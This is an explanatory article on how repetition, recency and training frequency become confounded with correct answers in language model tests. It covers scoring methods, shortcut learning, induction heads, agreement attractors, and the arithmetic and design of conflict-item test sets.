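# Frequency, recency and correctness in language model tests: how they become confounded and how to separate them

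## What frequency, recency and correctness mean in a test of a language model

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers and researchers test one by asking it questions and counting the correct answers. That count is hard to interpret when the correct answer also stands out in some simpler way, for instance because the text repeats it or mentions it last, or because it is unusually common or rare in writing generally. Suppose a story reads, "A key is in a drawer. Mira moves it to a bag." If the question is "Where is the key?", the correct answer, the bag, is also the last place mentioned.

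The key is in the bag. A model that worked out what happened to the key would give that answer, but so would a model that followed a much simpler rule, "take the last place mentioned", whatever the sentences meant. Small changes to the story make this rule give the wrong answer. The table shows the original story and three variants, with the answers that three simple rules would give.

| Story and question | Correct answer | Last mentioned | Most often mentioned | Mentioned least |
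|---|---|---|---|---|
| A key is in a drawer. Mira moves it to a bag. Where is the key? | bag | bag | tie | tie |
| A key is in a drawer. Mira plans to move it to a bag, but the bag is full and she gives up. Where is the key? | drawer | bag | bag | drawer |
| A key is in a drawer. Mira moves it to a bag and closes the drawer. Where is the key? | bag | drawer | drawer | bag |
| A key is in a drawer. Mira opens the drawer and moves the key to a bag. Where was the key at the start? | drawer | bag | drawer | bag |

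Choosing the last place mentioned gives the wrong answer on all three variants. The final column shows that choosing the place mentioned least gives the right answer for both the abandoned plan and the closed drawer. If a test author wrote only those two kinds of story to defeat one poor rule, a model could use this even worse rule and still answer every question correctly.

Researchers use longer stories of this kind, often about objects in boxes. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examines three language models, looking separately for internal traces of whether the text mentioned an object and of which box the object is now in.

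### Training, prompting and scoring

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the text so far. In their example, after "So long and thanks for" the word "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model is given billions of tokens of web pages and other text and predicts each token from the ones before it. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network, to make the actual next token more probable. It does not check whether the text is true. In later stages, developers train the model on instructions with suitable responses, pairs of better and worse responses, and problems whose answers they can verify.

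A prompt is the text that a user gives to the trained model, which continues it token by token. The model answers questions in the same way. If the prompt asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" becomes a probable next token, and once "Charles" has been added, "Darwin" becomes probable too. Jurafsky and Martin point out that prompting doesn't change the weights. It changes only the context, and with it the activations, which are the values the network computes to make a prediction. So a piece of text can affect an answer either by having shaped the weights during training or by appearing in the prompt.

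Most answers run to several tokens, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it. Testers usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

log P(answer | question) = log P(token 1 | question) + log P(token 2 | question, token 1) + …

Suppose an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8. Its probability is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and its log-probability is −0.693 − 0.223 = −0.916. A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the answer.

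There are two common ways to turn these numbers into a choice among options. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for such tests, illustrates both with a school science question, which asks whether the Earth's core is mainly basalt, iron, magma or quartz. In fill-in scoring, also called cloze scoring, the tester attaches each option to the question separately and picks the one with the highest log-probability. The prompt never contains the other options, so their order cannot matter, as *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) notes. For the same reason, the method doesn't work for an option such as "none of the above". In lettered multiple choice, the prompt lists the options as A to D, and the tester compares the probabilities of the letters. The model's choice can then depend on an option's position in the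 list as well as its content.

Some tests have the model write out its answer instead. Testers must do this when a developer keeps the model's probabilities private, as with the closed models in *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026). The tester may have the model choose the most probable token at every step, which gives one fixed answer per question, and then compare that answer with the reference answer. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 tests of language models and found that 81.3% used exact matching against a reference.

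In fill-in scoring, raw log-probabilities favour short answers because every extra token lowers the sum. Testers often divide the sum by the answer's length in tokens or bytes, two of the corrections that *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes. Raw log-probabilities also favour frequent phrases. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) warns that fill-in scoring can conflate how likely a text is as an answer with how likely it is as a piece of language.

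The usual remedy is to subtract the log-probability that the same answer has without the question. In an invented example, a model asked for the capital of Madagascar gives "Paris" a log-probability of −2.0 and "Antananarivo" −2.5, so "Paris" scores higher. After the prompt "Answer:" alone, the two have log-probabilities of −6.0 and −13.0. Subtracting these gives 4.0 for "Paris" and 10.5 for "Antananarivo", so "Antananarivo" now scores higher. This remedy does not suit every test. Gu and colleagues compared four ways of scoring on 15 models, and subtraction gave the best results for all 15 on the question set OpenBookQA. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the best continuation of a passage, dividing the log-probability by the number of characters in the answer was best for all 15.

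Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model's chosen answer is the correct one. Each question counts as 0 or 1, so a correct answer that barely beats the others counts as much as one with nearly all the probability. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* that a model's probability for the correct answer can also rise steadily through training without changing the score until that answer overtakes the others. Accuracy also depends on the format. Gu and colleagues collected published results on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and found that Llama3-8B scored 60.2% with fill-in scoring and 78.6% with lettered options, in results from two testers who both put 25 worked examples in the prompt. That 18-point gap is larger than many of the differences between models that people infer from such scores.

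### Senses of the three words

Text can affect an answer through training or through the prompt, so "frequency" has two meanings. Training frequency is how often a word, entity or fact occurs in the model's training text. Repetition in the prompt is how often a candidate answer occurs in the text that comes with the question. A prompt may mention Antananarivo ten times and Paris once, although Paris almost certainly appears far more often in the training text. Rarity is low frequency in either sense, and "mentioned least" in the key stories refers to rarity in the prompt.

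An answer's frequency also depends on what is counted. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, give the example of the options Paris, Tallinn and Antananarivo. Paris is by far the most prevalent when the count ignores the question, but the prevalence of Antananarivo rises when the count takes into account that the question asks for an African capital. A claim that the correct answer is "frequent" may therefore refer to how often the name appears overall or how often it appears with the subject of the question, and the two counts can favour different options.

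"Recency" has three senses. Recency in the prompt is how close to the question a candidate answer last appeared. Training-order recency is how late in training the model received a piece of text. Calendar recency is how recently a fact became true. For example, a prompt might contain a 2025 news report on who runs a company, followed by a 2019 report that names someone else. The name in the 2019 report is more recent in the prompt, while the name in the 2025 report is more recent by calendar date. Either could be more recent in training order, because developers don't have to train on documents in date order.

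"Correct" is also ambiguous, because an answer can be true in the world or true according to the text. Mira's key exists only in the story, so "bag" can be correct only according to the text. But if a prompt includes a passage that twice credits *The Origin of Species* to Alfred Russel Wallace, the correct answer to "Who wrote it, according to the passage?" is Wallace, while the correct answer to "Who wrote it?" is still Darwin. Training frequency favours Darwin and repetition in the prompt favours Wallace, so whether either kind of frequency helps the model depends on which sense of "correct" the test uses. If the question doesn't make this clear, the test's author cannot tell whether a model misread the passage or read it correctly and answered from its training instead.

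### Cues, shortcuts and confounds

A cue is a property of a candidate answer, such as being repeated or mentioned last, that a model could use to pick an answer without working out whether it is correct. A shortcut is a rule that picks an answer by a cue, such as "take the last place mentioned".

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use "shortcut" a little more narrowly, for rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more challenging conditions. In their toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could therefore sort the pictures in at least three ways: by shape, by location or by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). Testing the network on new pictures with the same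 layout would not show which rule it had learned. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned location. They also describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by colour until experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint. The rat story rests on a personal communication, so it is best taken as an illustration.

A confound is something that varies along with the thing a test is meant to measure and could produce the same score. In one test, for example, location and shape varied together, so success could have come from either. Bean and colleagues treat confounding as a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about the ability in question. Only 53.4% of the articles they reviewed offered any evidence of their test's construct validity.

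Whether a cue is a confound depends on the test items. An item is an agreeing item for a cue if following the cue gives the correct answer, and a conflict item if it gives a wrong one. The original key story is an agreeing item for "last mentioned", and the three variants are conflict items for it. The same item can have different labels for different cues. The closed-drawer story, for example, is a conflict item for "last mentioned" but an agreeing item for "mentioned least".

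Much of the literature uses the term "spurious correlations" here, which *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) says researchers do not define clearly or consistently. One strict definition counts any link between a single word and the correct label as spurious, which seems too strong. In the key stories, the word "plans" goes with the answer "drawer", and replacing "plans to move" with "moves" changes the answer, so a model should not ignore that word. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that features like this, which the right answer depends on, are the more common kind in language tasks. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) uses a toy grammar to show that a word can correlate with the label even when changing the word would not change the label, and that the correlation can be missing when changing the word would matter. He concludes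 that almost every feature correlates with the label somehow, so deciding which correlations are a threat takes knowledge of the subject.

### Cues as evidence

Frequency and recency are often good evidence. In *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (1991), the psychologists Anderson and Schooler studied *New York Times* text, parents' speech to children and email, and found that the frequency and recency of an item's past appearances predicted whether someone would need it again. *Reflections of the social environment in chimpanzee memory*, which applies their method to chimpanzees, explains that they tested how well a word's use over 100 days predicted its use on day 101. Human memory shows the same relationships, and Anderson and Schooler argued that it has adapted to them.

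Frequency carries some information about what is true, as well as about what people will need. The first football World Cup trophy has one true name, the Jules Rimet, and any number of false ones. On average, people meet the true version of a statement more often than any one false version, a point that *That's just like, your opinion, man* makes in explaining the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to rate repeated statements as truer. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* sets out one common explanation, that repetition makes a statement easier to process and people have learned from experience to take ease as a sign of truth. This habit misleads them when someone repeats a false statement.

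Frequency alone can help pick the correct answer to an exam question. Zotos and colleagues took factual questions from two university courses and a public science set, and searched Wikipedia for passages related to the answer options, without using the questions. They assigned each passage to the option closest to it in meaning. Always choosing the option with the most passages beat random guessing by up to 9.0%. The gain is modest, and they had picked factual questions because they expected the differences to be largest there, but a method that ignores the question ought to gain nothing.

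Gigerenzer (2023) argues in *Psychological AI* that relying on recency is likewise neither rational nor irrational in itself, and that its rationality depends on whether the world is stable. His main example is the rule that this week's share of flu-related doctor visits will equal last week's. Between 2007 and 2015, this rule had a mean error of 9%, against 20% for Google Flu Trends, which drew on some 50 million search terms. In a separate comparison, the rule was competitive one to two weeks ahead, but a neural network did better at three to four weeks.

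A model that answers "bag" because the bag came last is following a reasonable rule, since stories mostly report events in order and the latest place is usually the current one. Any mistake lies in reading the score as proof that the model keeps track of where things are. Tracking the key and picking the last place mentioned would both score 100% on a thousand stories like the original. If someone then relies on the model to read a warehouse log in which workers cancel transfers and reopen old bins, the two strategies will give different answers at the first cancelled transfer. Telling them apart beforehand requires either examining the model's internal activations or testing it on conflict items, where the last place mentioned is not the correct answer. Simple arithmetic is enough to work out how many conflict items are needed.

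## How ordinary text makes correct answers repeated, recent or rare

Conflict items are scarce in ordinary writing. When a test author writes questions about passages from newspapers or Wikipedia, simple cues and the truth will agree on most of them, even if the author didn't plan it. This happens because writers tend to stay on a topic, name the main person in a story repeatedly, keep verbs close to their subjects and tell events in order.

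### Rare words come in bursts

Most documents never mention Antananarivo, but one that mentions it once will probably mention it again, because the document is likely to be about Madagascar. Linguists call this clustering burstiness. In *Learning to Create and Reuse Words in Open-Vocabulary Neural Language Modeling*, Kawakami, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) describe the reuse of new words as one of the most characteristic statistical facts about language, and credit the observation about bursts to Church and Gale (1995).

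The right next word in a document is therefore often rare in the language overall but common in that document, and so are the correct answers to questions about it. If a news report describes a cyclone in Madagascar, the correct answer to "Which city did it hit?" will probably be rare in the training data but repeated in the prompt. A rule that favours repeated words would get this question right, but one that favours words common in the training data would not.

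An early way to build burstiness into a model is the cache language model. It mixes the probability from a general model, trained on a large body of text, with a probability from a cache, which is a store of the words that the current document has recently used:

P(next word) = λ × P_general(next word) + (1 − λ) × P_cache(next word)

In the simplest version, the cache probability is the number of times the word occurs among the last K words, divided by K. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. In an invented example, the general model gives "Antananarivo" a probability of 0.00001, the word occurs 3 times in the last 200 words, and λ is 0.9. The cache probability is 3/200 = 0.015, so the mixture gives 0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.015, or about 0.0015. This is roughly 150 times the general model's probability, and the calculation does not depend on what the document says about the city.

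Kawakami and colleagues built a neural version. Their cache holds up to 100 recent words, the network learns how much weight to give each one, and λ changes from word to word. They measured performance in bits per character, the average −log₂ probability per character, where lower is better. On WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, adding the cache lowered the figure from 1.670 to 1.500. On the Penn Treebank, an older collection, it fell only from 1.276 to 1.247. The standard version of the Penn Treebank replaces all but 10,000 word types with a placeholder, which removes most of the rare words that a cache could help with, and the researchers had expected little gain there.

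Their model used the cache mainly for bursty words such as proper names, and the general model for numbers and generic content words. So repetition is most useful as a cue for words like names, which are also the usual answers to factual test questions.

### How repetition teaches models to copy

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, need no separate cache, because they can learn during training to copy from the prompt. Whether they learn this depends on the training text. Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*, counted repeated strings of tokens in Wikipedia and two collections of web pages, using 50 million tokens and windows of 2,048 tokens. Even strings of 20 tokens recurred within a window, though the rates differed substantially between kinds of text. One example is a Wikipedia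 list of centaurs, in which entry after entry says that the centaur fought the Lapiths at Pirithous' wedding.

Shorter repetitions are almost unavoidable in long passages. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) found that over 95% of English web text passages of 16 tokens or fewer contained no repeated pair of adjacent tokens, but passages of 1,024 tokens without one were "very rare, if not non-existent".

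An induction head is a component of a transformer that matches the current token to an earlier occurrence and raises the probability of the token that came next. If a story has introduced Mira Okafor, an induction head makes "Okafor" more probable after the next "Mira". To find out what makes induction heads form, Aoyama and colleagues distinguished repetition frequency, which is how often a token has occurred before, from reliability, which is how often copying what followed it would be right. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens (the second A, B, E and F) have occurred before, so the repetition frequency is 0.4. Two of those four, A and E, are followed by the same token as the first time, so the reliability is 2/4 = 0.5. A model that copied after the second B would wrongly predict C instead of E.

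They then trained 60 small transformers on artificial text that imitated the word pairs of web pages, but they chose its frequency and reliability. Induction heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9. They did not form when the two numbers were swapped, even though both texts have the same share of repeated pairs (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09). In an equation fitted to all 60 models, the strength of the heads was more than twice as sensitive to reliability as to frequency. Repetition alone did not teach these networks to copy, because copying also had to be the right prediction often enough. The networks had only two layers and 50 million parameters, so the exact thresholds may not apply to large models.

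An earlier experiment connects burstiness to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on handwritten characters instead of text so that they could control the statistics. Each training sequence had eight images with their labels, followed by a ninth image that the model had to label. In the bursty sequences, three of the eight images belonged to the same class as the ninth. The model could label the ninth image either by remembering the label from earlier training or by finding it in the sequence. A second class also appeared three times, so the model could not succeed by choosing the most common label.

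As the number of bursty sequences in the training data rose, the models got better at labelling new characters from examples in the prompt and worse at recalling labels from training. When Chan and colleagues raised the number of classes from 100 to 1,600, so that each appeared less often, the models also relied more on the prompt. Only a skewed distribution, with a few very common classes and many rare ones, produced models that did both tasks well. Those models memorised the common classes but not the rare ones. Natural language has about the same skew, which suggests one reason why a model might answer from memory about a common subject such as Paris but use the prompt for a rarer one such as Antananarivo.

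Bratulić and colleagues dispute the role of burstiness. In their experiments with photographs and textures, bursty sequences produced no in-context learning unless some of the images were exact copies of the one to label. On the handwritten characters, a single exact copy was enough. They argue that exact copies make it easier for a network to learn which earlier item to match. The disagreement matters less for text than for images, because a repeated word is usually an exact copy. On either account, ordinary text rewards a model for reusing what the prompt already contains.

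### News stories repeat their main subject

A news report names the people it is about more often than anyone else, and a summary of the report will probably name them too. A rule that picks the name appearing most often in the report therefore has a good chance of correctly answering questions made from the summary. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, made about a million such questions from the bullet-point summaries of articles on the CNN and Daily Mail websites. They removed one name or other entity from a bullet point and asked the model to fill the gap using the article.

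"Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend" did guard against one kind of frequency, how often words appear together in training text. A model familiar with the Daily Mail could complete "Can fish oils help fight prostate X?" with "cancer" without reading the article. The paper therefore replaced every entity with an arbitrary marker, such as "ent193", and shuffled the markers each time the model received an item. It concluded that performance on the questions then "truly measures reading comprehension capability". That claim was too strong, because the markers removed training frequency as a cue but not repetition in the prompt. They may even have made counting easier, because different forms of the same name became one marker.

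The paper's baselines show how much counting could achieve. The first picks the entity that occurs most often in the article. The second picks the most frequent entity that the question doesn't already name, since a bullet point rarely mentions the same entity twice.

| Method | CNN, % correct | Daily Mail, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent entity | 33.2 | 25.5 |
| Most frequent entity not in the question | 39.3 | 32.8 |
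| Hand-built system that matches who did what to whom | 40.2 | 35.5 |
| Neural network that weights all words equally | 39.4 | 34.4 |
| Best neural network | 63.8 | 69.0 |

Articles in the two test sets contained about 25 entities on average, so a random guess would be right roughly 4% of the time. Counting was up to ten times as accurate, and on CNN it scored within one percentage point of a system that parsed the sentences. The network that gave all words equal weight also scored close to the second counting rule. It may have learned something like counting, but the two could have reached similar scores by answering different questions correctly.

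The best networks clearly did more than count, but it is hard to tell from the totals how much more. On CNN, the second rule is right on 39.3% of the questions. A network that got all of those right, by counting or otherwise, could reach 63.8% overall with an accuracy of only about 40% on the remaining 60.7%, the conflict items. Some later test sets, such as Who did What, left out many of the questions that simple baselines could answer.

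### The nearest noun is usually the subject

In English, a present-tense verb agrees with its subject, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". The subject is often the nearest noun before the verb, so a model could usually choose the right form by a recency rule, "agree with the last noun". "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" is a conflict item for this rule, because the last noun before the verb is "cabinet" but the subject is "keys". Linguists call "cabinet" here an attractor, meaning a noun that comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number.

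In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) collected about 1.35 million examples of subject-verb agreement from Wikipedia. They used 9% of them to train an LSTM, a network that processes text one word at a time and was standard before transformers, to predict whether a verb would be singular or plural from the words before it. They also trained comparison networks on only the nouns, in their original order, which gave them almost no information about grammar.

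| Test items | Errors with all words, % | Errors with nouns only, % |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 0.83 | 4.2 to 4.5 |
| Last noun before the verb is an attractor | 5.4 to 6.5 | 40 to 46.4 |
| Four attractors and no other nouns in between | 17.6 | up to 84 |

The two kinds of network look fairly similar in the first row, where even nouns alone gave over 95% accuracy, but very different in the other rows. *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018) explains that the total hides this difference because 95% of the agreement cases in this corpus had no attractor, and only 0.25% had three or more. A model could therefore get every sentence with an attractor wrong and still score 95%.

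The full network did much better than the nearest-noun rule, which is wrong by definition whenever the last noun is an attractor. But the network seems to have relied on another cue, the small grammatical words that mark where a clause begins. In sentences with one attractor inside a relative clause, its error rate was 9.9% when a word such as "that" introduced the clause, as in "The landmarks that this article lists here are…", and 25% when there was no such word.

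These results come from a network trained specifically to predict singular or plural. When Linzen and colleagues instead trained an LSTM to predict the next word, as language models do, it made errors on more than half of the sentences with four attractors, which is worse than guessing. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018), a study of Basque, takes this as a sign that the network relied at least partly on local cues. That seems right, because a model that merely lacked the rule would be wrong about half the time, and following nearby nouns would make it wrong more often. Linzen and colleagues concluded that predicting the next word was not a sufficient training signal for learning the structural rule.

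Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018) contradicted that conclusion in *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*, finding on the same test that LSTMs do learn these dependencies if they are large enough. According to *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), Gulordava and colleagues obtained high accuracy from next-word training in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. But even the larger LSTMs had an error rate about ten times as high with four attractors as with none. Marvin and Linzen found poor performance on nested sentences that are rare in ordinary text, such as "The farmer that the parents love swims".

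Average performance can reveal little about such cases. *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* describes a model from this period built only on attention, the mechanism at the centre of transformers. It predicted the average word better than a recurrent network did, but made three times as many errors on sentences with four attractors. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) recounts that a year later the transformer BERT was nearly perfect on the agreement task, with no noticeable drop for multiple attractors. The error rates of 2016 are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do.

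It is still unclear where a model learns the structural rule, since most sentences fit the nearest-noun rule equally well. To study this, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, removed sentences with a noun phrase between subject and verb, which can distinguish the two rules, from their Wikipedia training text. They also removed deeply nested sentences. They then trained small transformers, the size of the smallest GPT-2 model, on two such corpora in turn, each with 50 million tokens. The first corpus was English, German, Russian or Japanese, and the second was always English. The models scored between 51% and 56% on constructed sentence pairs that test agreement with attractors, where chance is 50%.

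When the researchers put informative sentences back into half of the first English corpus, accuracy rose from 56.0% to 61.5%. Evidence from German, Russian or Japanese raised English accuracy by less than two points. The models were small, and the researchers froze most of the network during the second stage, so ordinary training might produce larger gains. Still, these models did not learn the structural rule from text consistent with both rules. Much of what models learn about the structural rule seems to come from the uncommon sentences in which the two rules disagree, and tests also rely heavily on these sentences to tell the rules apart.

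### Texts often state the latest situation last

New entries in minutes, laboratory notebooks and repair logs go at the end, so the last value mentioned is usually the current one, as in the original story about Mira's key. A stale value, one that the text has since replaced, is further from the question.

This claim rests on everyday experience of how people write, not on counts like those for agreement, and it depends heavily on the kind of text. News reports often put the latest event first. Hermann and colleagues print a passage about the television presenter Jeremy Clarkson that opens with a lawyer's statement on Friday that a BBC producer will not press charges against him. It then reports the BBC's decision on Wednesday to drop Clarkson, followed by the attack on the producer that led to that decision. Most CVs, and email threads with the newest message on top, also start with the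 latest item. A model that always took the last value could therefore look competent on repair logs but do very badly on news.

Recency and repetition can also favour different answers. A patient's notes may give a dose of 5 mg in six places and then record a change to 10 mg only once. The current dose is then the most recent one, not the most repeated. Some tests extend this pattern to long streams of updated values.

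### When the repeated or recent answer is wrong

The same writing habits make copying and counting fail in fairly predictable places. Copying fails when two things share part of a name. An article on evolution may contain "Charles Darwin" twenty times before it reaches "his friend, the geologist Charles", where copying gives "Darwin" but the next word should be "Lyell". Counting fails when the answer is a minor figure. In the passage about Clarkson, the question is which producer will not press charges against him. The counting rule skips Clarkson because his name is in the question, then picks the BBC, the most frequent entity left in the passage. The correct answer is Oisin Tymon, whose name appears only once.

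A rule that picks the most frequent answer is less reliable on text that corrects an error, because the writer has to repeat the error to correct it. An article debunking a rumour may state the rumour in the headline, quote two people who believed it and describe how it spread, but give the true account in one sentence. Popular misconceptions cause a similar problem across whole collections of text, because people repeat the false version most. When a question asks about a quantity that tends to go with fame, such as the size of a city, the better-known name is often but not always the right answer.

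In legal documents, repetition and recency can both point to the wrong answer. Suppose a tenancy agreement refers to a notice period of 30 days in five clauses, and an amendment at the end reads, "The notice period is now 60 days. This replaces the previous period of 30 days." The period mentioned most often and most recently is 30 days, so a tenant who relied on either repetition or recency would give notice 30 days too late.

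## Building test sets in which the cues and the correct answer disagree

A single accuracy score mixes questions on which a cue helps with questions on which it misleads. Scoring agreeing items and conflict items separately lets researchers estimate how often a model follows the cue. The arithmetic is simple, but the estimate depends on assumptions that are easy to break, and much of the work of building a test set goes into keeping them roughly true.

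### What two scores can identify

Suppose each question has two options, and a model does one of three things. It works out the truth with probability p, follows the cue with probability q, or guesses with probability g, so p + q + g = 1. On an agreeing item, the model can lose a mark only by guessing wrong. On a conflict item, it also loses one whenever it follows the cue. If A is the accuracy on agreeing items and C is the accuracy on conflict items, then:

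A = p + q + g/2 = 1 − g/2

C = p + g/2

Subtracting C from A leaves q, and adding the two gives 1 + p. The two scores therefore give all three probabilities:

q = A − C

p = A + C − 1

g = 2(1 − A)

For example, a model that scores 96% on agreeing items and 70% on conflict items has q = 0.26, p = 0.66 and g = 0.08. It works out the correct answer on about two-thirds of the questions. If 90% of the questions in a test set taken from ordinary text are agreeing items, the same model will score 0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 93.4%.

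Many different models could get that 93.4%. One that never used the cue would need to work out the correct answer on 86.8% of the questions and guess on the rest. One that never guessed could get the same score by working out the correct answer on only 34% and following the cue on the other 66%. A model that only followed the cue would score 90%.

Psychologists use a similar method to separate conscious memory of a word from a feeling that it is familiar. In one condition, both memory and familiarity lead people to call the word "old". In the other, the instructions make conscious memory lead people to answer "new", while familiarity still leads them to answer "old". The method works less well when people's general readiness to answer "old" differs between the conditions, and the version for language models has similar weaknesses.

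### When the arithmetic goes wrong

The formulas assume that a model never makes a mistake when it tries to work out the truth. If it is right only 90% of the time when it tries, on both kinds of item, the estimate of q stays the same because the errors lower A and C equally, but the estimate of p is too low and the estimate of g is too high. For example, a model with p = 0.8, q = 0.1 and g = 0.1 would score A = 0.87 and C = 0.77, and the formulas would give p = 0.64, q = 0.10 and g = 0.26.

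A more serious problem arises if conflict items are harder for reasons unrelated to the cue. A model that ignores the cue completely might work out the truth on 92% of agreeing items but only 40% of conflict items, perhaps because their wording is odder, and guess on the rest. Its scores would be 0.92 + 0.04 = 96% and 0.40 + 0.30 = 70%, exactly as in the first example, so the formula would give q = 0.26 even though the model never follows the cue. To guard against this, a test author has to make the two kinds of item as alike as possible in everything except the cue. A clearly negative p or q is a sign that the assumptions have failed, but they can also fail without producing one, as they do here.

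The three probabilities also describe a whole set of questions, so they do not show which answers came from the cue. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) tries to sort individual answers into exact recall, heuristics and guesswork.

A high p doesn't guarantee sound reasoning either, because p covers any process that reaches the correct answer without the cue. *Causality can systematically address the monsters under the bench(marks)* (Leeb, Jin and Schölkopf, 2025) gives the example of a gangster who wants to collect $10,000 in protection money before 7 pm. He starts at 4:30, collects about $800 from each business and needs 10 minutes to get from one to the next. A chatbot calculated that this would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, until 7:50, but still answered that he would finish before 7. The answer was correct, because he needs only about two hours, but the calculation was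 wrong.

A test author also needs enough conflict items. The standard error of C, which measures how much the score typically varies between samples of questions, is √(C(1 − C)/n) for n items. When C is 0.70, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points with 100 conflict items and 2.0 points with 500. A 95% confidence interval, about two standard errors each way, runs from 61% to 79% with 100 items and from 66% to 74% with 500. This uncertainty carries over to p and q. If only one natural question in ten is a conflict item, collecting 500 of them takes about 5,000 questions. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, and 500 stories that differ only in the name of the object may be closer to one independent question than to 500.

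With more than two options, q is still A − C, and the wrong answers also help distinguish cue-following from guessing. On a conflict item, a model that follows the cue always picks the cued option, while wrong guesses spread across all the wrong options.

### Several cues at once

When a test involves several cues, balancing each one separately is not enough. The table gives invented results for a model on 200 stories about where an object is. The last place mentioned is correct in 100 stories and wrong in 100, and the same is true of the place mentioned most often.

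| | Last place mentioned is correct | Last place mentioned is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Most-mentioned place is correct | 19 of 20 right (95%) | 72 of 80 right (90%) |
| Most-mentioned place is wrong | 48 of 80 right (60%) | 10 of 20 right (50%) |
| All stories | 67 of 100 right (67%) | 82 of 100 right (82%) |

In the bottom row, which combines the two rows above, the model does worse when the last place mentioned is correct, as if it avoided that place. But in each of the two rows above, it does better, by 5 and 10 points. This is Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups removes or reverses a pattern found in every one of them. It happens here because the model relies heavily on repetition, and repetition gives the wrong answer in 80 of the 100 stories where recency gives the right one. Medical notes that record a change of dose only once could easily produce the same imbalance.

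The remedy is to make the cues independent by including every combination of them equally often. With 50 stories in each of the four combinations, and accuracy within each combination unchanged, the model would score 77.5% when the last place is correct and 70% when it is wrong. The effect of recency would be 7.5 points, in the right direction. Each extra cue doubles the number of combinations, so four cues require 16. If two cues agree on every item, their effects can't be separated, however many items the test has. The same problem, called aliasing, occurs when researchers fit probes to a model's activations.

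Comparing within groups is not always right, however. Leeb and colleagues point out that the correct analysis depends on assumptions about what causes what, and that holding a variable fixed can be a mistake if the cue has part of its effect through that variable. If an author adds a final sentence about the drawer to a story, the drawer becomes the last place mentioned, but it is also mentioned one more time. The author has to remove an earlier mention of the drawer to measure the effect of recency alone, but should leave the earlier mentions as they are to measure the total effect of adding the sentence.

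### Removing questions that simple rules solve

One way to balance a test set is to start with natural questions and discard many of those that simple rules answer correctly. Onishi, Wang and colleagues (*Who did What*, 2016) used this method to produce more than 200,000 questions about people in the news. They made each question by deleting a person's name from the first sentence of a news article. They paired it with a passage from a second article about the same events, published within two weeks of the first. The answer options were two to five people named in the passage.

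They then tested four rules. Two picked a person from the passage, one choosing the first person mentioned and the other the person mentioned most. The other two used a simple language model trained on news text, one to find the name that best fitted the gap given a few neighbouring words, and the other to find the most common surname.

| Rule | Correct before removal, % | Correct after removal, % |
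|---|---|---|
| First person in the passage | 60 | 32 |
| Person mentioned most often | 61 | 33 |
| Name that best fits the gap | 53 | 33 |
| Most common surname | 43 | 32 |
| Random guess | 32 | 32 |

Onishi and colleagues sorted the questions into 16 groups by which of the rules solved them. They then calculated what share of each group to keep, so as to retain as many questions as possible while reducing every rule's accuracy to about the level of guessing. Even so, they had to remove 49.9% of the questions.

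They kept some of the questions that the rules solve. If they had removed all of them, the person mentioned most often would never have been the answer, and a model could have scored higher by avoiding that person. This is the problem with the key stories that a model can solve by choosing the place mentioned least. A cue stops being useful when it is right only as often as a guess, which is half the time with two options and about a third of the time here.

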